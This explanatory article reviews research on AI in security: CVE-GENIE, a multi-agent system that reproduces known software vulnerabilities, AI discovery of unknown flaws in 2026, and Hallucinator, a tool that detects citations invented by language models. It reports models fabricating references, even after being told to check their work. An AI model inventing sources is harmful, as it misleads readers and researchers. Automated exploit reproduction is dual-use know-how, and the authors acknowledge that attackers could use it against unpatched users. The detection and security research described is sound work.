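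The CVE-GENIE paper cites SecLLMHolmes for two of its design choices. Models had struggled with long and complicated code, so CVE-GENIE gives each agent a narrow task and only the information it needs. Their reasoning had also been unreliable, so a second model reviews it. To handle changing answers, the team reran failed cases from a clean start, up to three times in the main test. While SecLLMHolmes had to compare models' explanations with an expert's, CVE-GENIE can run the software and record what happens.

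The main test used 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models CVE-GENIE uses. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of them (51%), across 267 projects and 22 programming languages. Of those 428 CVEs, 231 had no published demonstration to copy. The average cost was $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.40, still far less than an expert would charge for ten hours of work.

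The success rate was 73% for software libraries, 45% for web applications and 18% for desktop programs. The agents can only type commands, so they often cannot reproduce flaws that require clicking through a graphical interface. In 198 cases the system ran out of money or time, usually while installing the software or writing the program that triggers the flaw. A CVE counted as reproduced when the result passed the system's own checks. The critics tended to be too strict, which lowers the risk of false successes but led them to reject some valid reproductions.

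To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time and tried 15 CVEs again:

| Version of the system | CVEs reproduced, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 15 |
| Without the agent that plans the installation | 13 |
| Without the Processor's summary | 9 |
| Without the Verifier's critic | 8 |
| Without any feedback | 5 |
| One model (OpenAI's o3) with all the tools | 0 |

The researchers chose these 15 because the complete system reproduced them consistently, so the other versions could not do better. They also allowed the single model 100 tool calls in total, while CVE-GENIE allows each of its agents 60. A score of zero is still striking, since the same model, o3, wrote the triggering programs and the checks inside CVE-GENIE. The result applies to those 15 cases and to a model from 2025.

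The team relied mainly on OpenAI's models and thanked four of the company's employees for guidance. It chose its models by comparing ten from six companies, though it graded much of that comparison by hand.

CVE-GENIE reproduces known vulnerabilities rather than discovering new ones. A CVE entry identifies the affected software and usually the kind of flaw, and the published fix often shows which lines are faulty. Given only the written description, the system still reproduced nine of the 15 CVEs, but even a description can name the faulty function. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has none of this information and may be searching code that has no flaw. The 51% is therefore weak evidence of how well the models would discover vulnerabilities.

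The researchers acknowledge that attackers could use such a system against people who have not yet installed a patch. They included only flaws with a public patch and released the code and results, arguing that defenders gain more from realistic test cases than attackers do.

### Finding unknown flaws in 2026

The 2023 verdict no longer holds. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5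 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, which is generally available, comparable to Mythos Preview at this work.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because the program prioritizes the most serious findings. The rate also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. By November, developers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws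 reported to them, or 12%. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

These results overturn two of the SecLLMHolmes findings. The best models can now detect flaws in real projects, and false alarms need not overwhelm the correct reports. But the 2026 figures do not come from paired samples or edited code, so they do not measure how often a current model would flag a repaired program or change its answer when someone renames a function.

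Other models still have some of the old faults. In tests for Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, a DeepSeek model described a flaw correctly and then concluded that the code was not vulnerable. PaLM2 had made the same kind of mistake in 2023, when it listed the dangerous characters that a filter missed but declared the program safe. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, reported that leading models found one flaw inconsistently, while a model running on a local computer found it every time because a simple program had it check the project file by file.

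A test by Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, also supports CVE-GENIE's division of a large job into small ones. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that, for one class of flaw, two models given only a prompt scored 39% and 32% on a measure that combines flaws found with false alarms avoided. The company's own system, which surrounds a model with purpose-built software, scored 53% to 61%.

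## Checking scientific papers for references invented by AI

In 2025 Stringhini was program chair of the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC), in charge of selecting its papers. He began to notice hallucinated references in the submissions, according to the Boston University article *Fictional Bibliographies* (Kleber, 2026). These are citations, usually produced by a language model, to works that do not exist or to real works with invented details. Early in 2026 he and Jeremy Blackburn, his colleague from the iDRAMA Lab, built a program called Hallucinator to find them.

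*Is This the Real Life?* (Stringhini and Blackburn, 2026) reports that the program chairs of USENIX Security, a leading conference in computer security, rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions (1.8%) in the first cycle for 2026 because they contained invented references. The problem was worse in machine learning. Other researchers had found more than 300 papers with such references at language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and the company GPTZero had found 100 invented citations in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) later gave a higher estimate, that roughly one in twenty 2025 papers at both NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were likely invented.

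Some authors have a model write the whole paper, and others use it for a paragraph or a single supporting citation. Stringhini and Blackburn repeatedly saw paragraphs on earlier research in which every reference was invented. The model had written the claims and then made up sources to support them.

### How Hallucinator works

The program first extracts the reference list from a PDF and splits each entry into title, authors and any identifiers. A PDF doesn't mark where the authors end and the title begins, and line breaks split words. Stringhini and Blackburn tried existing extraction tools, found none reliable, and wrote their own rules for 20 reference formats.

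Hallucinator then looks up each reference in several databases, including DBLP for computer science and PubMed for medicine. A reference passes if its title and authors match a record, with a small allowance for typing errors. The program ignores the year and the venue, because one conference can go by several names and many papers appear online before publication. If the entry includes a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or an arXiv number, Hallucinator also checks where it leads, because invented references often carry another paper's identifier.

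If the databases hold no match, the program can search the web, and it labels those results as weaker evidence. A person judges any references still unresolved. Google Scholar has the widest coverage but blocks automated queries, so Hallucinator gives the user a ready-made link to search it by hand. The paper lists nine sources, and by June 2026 there were 13, including one for United States legislation.

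In one of the paper's examples, Stringhini and Blackburn asked ChatGPT 5.2 for prominent papers on fuzzing, a way of testing software with unexpected input. It named a real paper about a tool called QSYM and gave the right conference and year, USENIX Security 2018, but the wrong authors. It listed Sang Kil Yun, Junghwan R. Kim, Kwangkeun Lee, Maverick Woo and Il Paek. The real authors are Insu Yun, Sangho Lee, Meng Xu, Yeongjin Jang and Taesoo Kim. A search by title alone would miss the error, and a hurried reviewer might too, since three of the five surnames are right. Hallucinator compares the full author lists and flags the mismatch, so the user can look up the real authors.

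In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) confirmed 30 hallucinated references in computing education papers. Of these, 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors.

### A checker without AI, written by AI

Hallucinator flags references by comparing text with database records, without using a language model. A program chair can therefore see why it flagged each one and repeat the search. Kleber adds that this method is faster and uses fewer resources than giving the job to an AI agent.

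An experiment in the paper suggests a further reason. Stringhini and Blackburn asked two models to write a survey of research on social network abuse. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 invented six of its 50 references, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 invented three of its 53. When the models were told to check and correct their work, Claude left one invented reference in place, while Codex fixed one but added another, leaving six. The experiment tested each model only once, and neither had a tool like Hallucinator to consult.

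Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, wrote nearly all of the code. Stringhini agreed with Kleber that this was ironic, but said, "I wouldn't have had time to develop that without the help of AI."

The assistant was good at writing and testing the text patterns that pick references out of a PDF. The two researchers gave it papers whose source files they also had, so it could compare the references it extracted with the correct entries and revise the patterns until the two matched. A program now collects new papers from arXiv every day for the same purpose, and the assistant tests each revision on older papers to check that it breaks nothing. The assistant also built a working terminal interface in about half a day, which the researchers think would have taken them weeks.

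The coding assistant did badly at writing the code that limits how often Hallucinator queries each database. Stringhini and Blackburn had written such code many times themselves, yet they spent several days on it, mostly supervising the assistant. They call its first design for running many checks at once "bad" because the parts of the program shared data in a way that made it hard to add new databases. In their experience, the assistant needs more planning and supervision as a project moves away from familiar kinds of code. In February 2026 they began moving the program from Python to Rust, partly because Rust catches many faults before a program runs and produces error messages the assistant can use.

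### Results at two conferences and on NeurIPS papers

At ACSAC 2025, eight of 408 submissions (2%) contained several invented references each, and the chairs rejected them without review. Kleber's description of the submissions as "riddled" with fabrications is therefore too strong. The code's recorded history begins on 21 January 2026, so the ACSAC check presumably used an earlier version. At ICWSM 2026, a conference on social media research, 11 of about 298 submissions in the January cycle had such references. One reference was so plausible that the program chair it named as an author had to check their own list of publications.

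In both cases the researchers looked up every flagged reference on Google Scholar. An entry there does not prove that a work exists, because they found entries for some invented works. Google Scholar had indexed citations to these works in AI-generated papers on arXiv.

The fullest test used the 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had found inventions:

| Outcome | References |
|---|---|
| Verified automatically | 2,469 |
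| Skipped as non-academic | 8 |
| Flagged, and confirmed as invented | 107 |
| Flagged wrongly: real work missing from the sources | 10 |
| Flagged wrongly: error in reading or matching the entry | 32 |
| Flagged wrongly: author lists differed for a harmless reason | 23 |

About six in ten flags were therefore correct. The harmless differences included reports credited to a company instead of its staff, and database records with no authors. Hallucinator can read an author's bibliography file instead of the PDF, which should remove many of the reading errors. However, conferences often receive only the PDF.

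Authors had already corrected 26 of the 100 invented references on GPTZero's list before the test. Hallucinator flagged 71 of the other 74 and misread the titles of the remaining three. It also found 36 that GPTZero had not listed. The total number Hallucinator missed is unknown, because the comparison would not reveal invented references that both programs missed.

The share of correct flags would be lower in an ordinary batch of submissions, because every paper in this test contained invented references. The test produced 65 false alarms in 50 papers, or 1.3 per paper. At that rate, the ICWSM chairs would have had to clear nearly 400 false alarms to find 11 offending papers. This is feasible, since the researchers sorted through the NeurIPS flags in minutes, but a chair who skipped this check would reject many honest authors.

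### An independent comparison

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested Hallucinator and four other tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked all the references by hand and found problems in 33.

| Tool | Problems caught, out of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
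| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

None of the other tools did better than Hallucinator on both counts. But Hallucinator wrongly flagged 39% of the real references, compared with under 3% in its developers' own test. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, gaps in the databases and limits on access to them. One document supplied 65 of the 104 references, so errors in reading its bibliography could account for much of the difference. Their set also included errors in venue and publication status, which Hallucinator does not check. The comparison is too small to establish Hallucinator's error rate, but it is good evidence that the rate can be far higher than the NeurIPS test suggests.

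The estimate of one paper in twenty also comes from RefChecker, which wrongly flagged half of the real references. Russinovich and colleagues rechecked unresolved cases by searching the web, but the estimate still needs some caution. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how wrong such a count can be. İlter had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 AI surveys could not be resolved, then repeated the audit using the papers' source files and found that none of the 939 suspect citations was fabricated. The new audit did find 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, mostly in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing.

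### Misconduct or carelessness?

Stringhini and Blackburn argue that hallucinated references are scientific misconduct however they got into a paper, and that conferences should reject without review any paper that contains them. Authors are responsible for everything they submit, and if they have not checked their references, readers have no reason to trust their results. Later papers may also repeat a false claim until the field accepts it. Stringhini calls the references "just a symptom we can measure" of a wider and often undisclosed use of AI. But he and Blackburn write that they are "not luddites" and expect AI to speed up research, provided that authors check what it produces.

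The chairs of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, acted on the same view when they rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted for 2026. Human experts had first confirmed that works cited in those papers did not exist.

The main objection is that misconduct implies intent, or at least recklessness, and a false reference proves neither. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, made the point about intent in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Maxim Topaz, who led the analysis, said that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and that many were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not verified a model's output. He favors correcting a paper when the reference is incidental to its findings. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI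 conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the NeurIPS board took a similar position, suggesting that an author might have asked a model only to format a citation.

In *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), Jessica Hullman describes a friend who gave a model a complete and correct list of references just before a deadline and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that did not exist and listed the friend as one of its authors. Hullman still wants conferences to treat invented references like invented results, since authors who use these tools know the risk. People can also get an author wrong in ways that nobody can reconstruct afterward. Badalova and Mayr's own reference list includes a real work, Hallucinator, but wrongly credits it to "Bianchini, G."

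Stringhini and Blackburn acknowledge "different levels of AI use and misconduct" but do not answer the point about intent. They do argue against letting authors simply correct the reference, because if a model wrote a claim and then invented a source for it, replacing the source leaves a possibly false claim in the paper. This argument is convincing for the invented paragraphs they saw at conferences, but it does not apply to Hullman's friend, whose claims and real sources were sound. The objection about intent does little to weaken their case for rejection, since a conference can reject a careless paper without deciding what its authors intended. But it is a reason not to call every invented reference misconduct, a finding that can affect a researcher's career for years.

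The biologist David Sanders offers a narrower standard in Grove's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (2026). He would count invented references as misconduct if they are repeated and show intent or recklessness. The eight ACSAC papers, which each contain several invented references, might well meet that standard.

### Real references, unsupported claims

Cheats could run Hallucinator on their own papers and remove whatever it flags. Stringhini and Blackburn accept this because they would rather see invented references disappear before submission, and because readers can at least compare a claim with a source that exists. They write that the faults SecLLMHolmes exposed in 2023 became rarer as models improved but did not vanish, and they expect the same of invented references. The economist Jim Miller, who compared an invented reference to a speeding ticket, told Grove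 in June 2026 that such references would be gone within a few years or even months.

Even a perfect version of Hallucinator could not check whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis (2026) considers this the more important question and wants conferences to ask for fewer references, each tied to a claim. Stringhini and Blackburn plan to work on this question next, and they expect to use AI for the check itself because it requires interpreting what a paper says.
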